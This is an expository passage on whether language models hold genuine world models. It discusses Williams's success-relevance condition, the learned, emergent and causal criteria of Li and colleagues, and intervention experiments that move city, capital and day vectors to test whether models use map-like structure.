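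*Success relevance* requires that the system do better because its internal structure matches the particular thing it is supposed to represent. Williams imagines that distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain happen to match distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy. Even if the frog's brain uses the distances between its activity patterns, their match with the asteroids doesn't help it catch flies.

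Rats provide a more convincing case. Some cells in a rat's hippocampus fire when it is in a particular place, and cells for adjacent places are strongly connected to each other. In several models of route planning, the rat's brain uses these connections to find a short route before the rat moves, and the rat reaches its goal because the connections match the layout of its surroundings.

A language model could pass a structural test because it matches the statistics of text, which in turn match the world. Its match with the world would then be only a side effect. For colours, the model might be using the contexts in which people write "turquoise" and "navy" rather than the similarity of the colours. For maps, Karkada and colleagues' theory implies that the distances between vectors that only summarise word statistics can be in the right order. A distance-order test therefore can't distinguish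 a model that represents the world from one that only matches the statistics of text, even if tau is 1.

The structure of text and the structure of the world may not be rival explanations of a model's success, since a map copied from another map is still a map of the country. Williams answers that this depends on what counts as success. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone had heard. "Warsaw" would now be the wrong answer to a question about Poland's capital, but it would still be the most likely next word in most texts. The structure of text explains the model's success if its task is to predict text, but if its task is to answer truthfully, the text helps only as long as it agrees with the world.

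Williams decides which task a model has by looking at how it was trained, much as Coelho Mollo and Millière do. A model trained only to predict text succeeds when it gives probable continuations, whereas training on human feedback can make truth part of the task. But the task doesn't settle what the model uses internally. A model continuing a text by someone who is bad at geography might start from the real capitals and then introduce plausible mistakes, using the structure of the world to predict false sentences.

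Søgaard thinks language models already meet the exploitation condition, because models whose structure is closer to that of other languages or databases also do better on practical tasks. But this is a correlation across models, and more training can improve both the structural match and task performance. Vulić and colleagues found, for instance, that word vectors from small samples of text are hard to align. To show that the structure causes the success, researchers have to change the structure within one model.

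### Criteria for a world model

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, a "world model", turn similar requirements into conditions that can be tested. They start from a world W and some process of observation, α, that produces the network's input X. The network turns X into activations Z by a function f₁, then turns Z into an output Y by a function f₂. The activations contain a world model M if there are two simple functions, φ₁ from the world to M and g from the activations to M, such that

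φ₁(w) = g(f₁(α(w)))

for each state w of the world. The table applies this to their main example and to the case of geography. In the example, a 2017 network learned to predict the next character in Amazon reviews, and one of its neurons tracked whether the review was positive.

| | Sentiment neuron | Map of places |
|---|---|---|
| World, W | Reviewers and their feelings | The Earth |
| Input, X | Text of the reviews | Text that names places |
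| World model, M | The writer's sentiment | Latitude and longitude |
| φ₁ | A person judges the sentiment | Someone looks the place up |
| g | Read off one neuron | A linear probe |

For places, the equation means that the probe gives their atlas coordinates. In practice, it only has to hold approximately. Both functions must belong to a class of simple functions chosen in advance. Without that restriction, Newman's objection would apply again, because with a complicated enough g one could find a model of almost anything.

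Li and colleagues add three conditions to exclude trivial cases:

- The world model is *learned* if no equally simple function could read M directly from the input.
- It is *emergent* if no simple function could read M from the output. A network trained to report sentiment would fail this condition, because its task already requires it to produce M.
- It is *causal* if M predicts some varying aspect of the output, including when researchers change the activations.

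The sentiment neuron is causal. When researchers held it at zero, the network wrote negative reviews, and when they held it at one, it wrote positive ones. The neuron is not *causally complete*. That would require M to determine the entire output, and the next character depends on more than sentiment.

These conditions concern what happens inside a network, so perfect behaviour is not enough to meet them. A program could predict every position in noughts and crosses by looking up the sequence of moves in a table, but Li and colleagues would not call that a model of the game.

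They say that more work is needed before Gurnee and Tegmark's map counts as learned, because simple statistics of which words occur together already contain a rough linear map. Whether it counts as learned depends on what one treats as the input. If the input is a place's name, which is what a language model receives, the map is learned, because probes on Llama-2 did much better than Garg's predictors based on the letters of names. If the input is the statistics of the training text, much of the map was already there, because static vectors for whole places reached most of the same R². Barenholtz removed what static vectors could predict and still found order within countries, which is better evidence of learning because it goes beyond those statistics.

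A proposed world model could meet all three conditions and still be a model of text. Changing the sentiment neuron's activation changes the reviews as expected, but the neuron might track the vocabulary of happy customers rather than their feelings. The causal condition corresponds to Williams's causal sensitivity, but none of the three conditions corresponds to success relevance.

### Moving a representation

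The most direct way to test whether a network uses a structure is to change the representation and check whether the network's behaviour changes as the structure predicts. If a model uses a map of cities, for example, moving Tokyo's vector to Lima's position should make the model answer as if Tokyo were in Peru, and an equally large change in an unrelated direction should not. Showing only that a change makes the answers wrong is weak evidence, because almost any large change can do that.

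Jack Merullo, Carsten Eickhoff and Ellie Pavlick came close to this in a 2024 experiment that Williams describes. They took the vector that a language model added when it went from "Poland" to "Warsaw", and added it while the model was processing other countries. This pushed the model from "China" towards "Beijing" and from "Somalia" towards "Mogadishu". The intervention had no effect in 37 percent of cases, and often it made the right capital more likely without changing the answer. Still, the same vector worked for many countries, which is good evidence that the model uses this relation between vectors, but it isn't evidence that the model has a map, because one can know every capital without knowing where any of them is.

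*More than Correlation*, which compared distances between countries with distances between vectors, also reports an experiment that changed two models' activations for cities. When the researchers pushed a city's activations away from the values that fit its true coordinates, the models became significantly worse at naming its country. Pushing the activations towards those values helped, but much less. Williams objects that the models had learned only to predict text, so their success should be measured by how probable their answers are rather than by how true they are. Williams also points out that the researchers changed only the match with geography, so the result doesn't show whether changing the match with text statistics would have had a larger effect.

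A model's representation can match the structure of the world in one respect without the model using other parts of that structure. In a 2026 experiment, Gupta and colleagues moved a day's vector towards the next day, and the predicted hour changed far less than when they moved the vector equally far off the ring. The days are in the right order on the ring, but the model doesn't appear to use the space between them as time.

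Beckmann and colleagues got a positive result with the network that learned from random walks through Manhattan. Its compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69 when they kept correcting its internal position. Bringing the internal state closer to the true state made the behaviour more accurate, as Williams's condition requires. But the rival explanation hardly arises here, because the training sequences were walks through the street network, and the streets determine how a walk can continue. Ordinary text is less closely tied to the world.

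Williams therefore proposes an experiment on cases where word statistics don't match the facts. Sydney probably occurs with "Australia" more often than the capital, Canberra, does, and Lagos with "Nigeria" more often than Abuja. Researchers could adjust a model's vectors to fit either the real capitals or the word statistics more closely, and compare how each change affects its performance. If fitting the capitals improves performance more, the model is using a correspondence with the world. If fitting the word statistics does, it is using the structure of text, even if its vectors match a map well.
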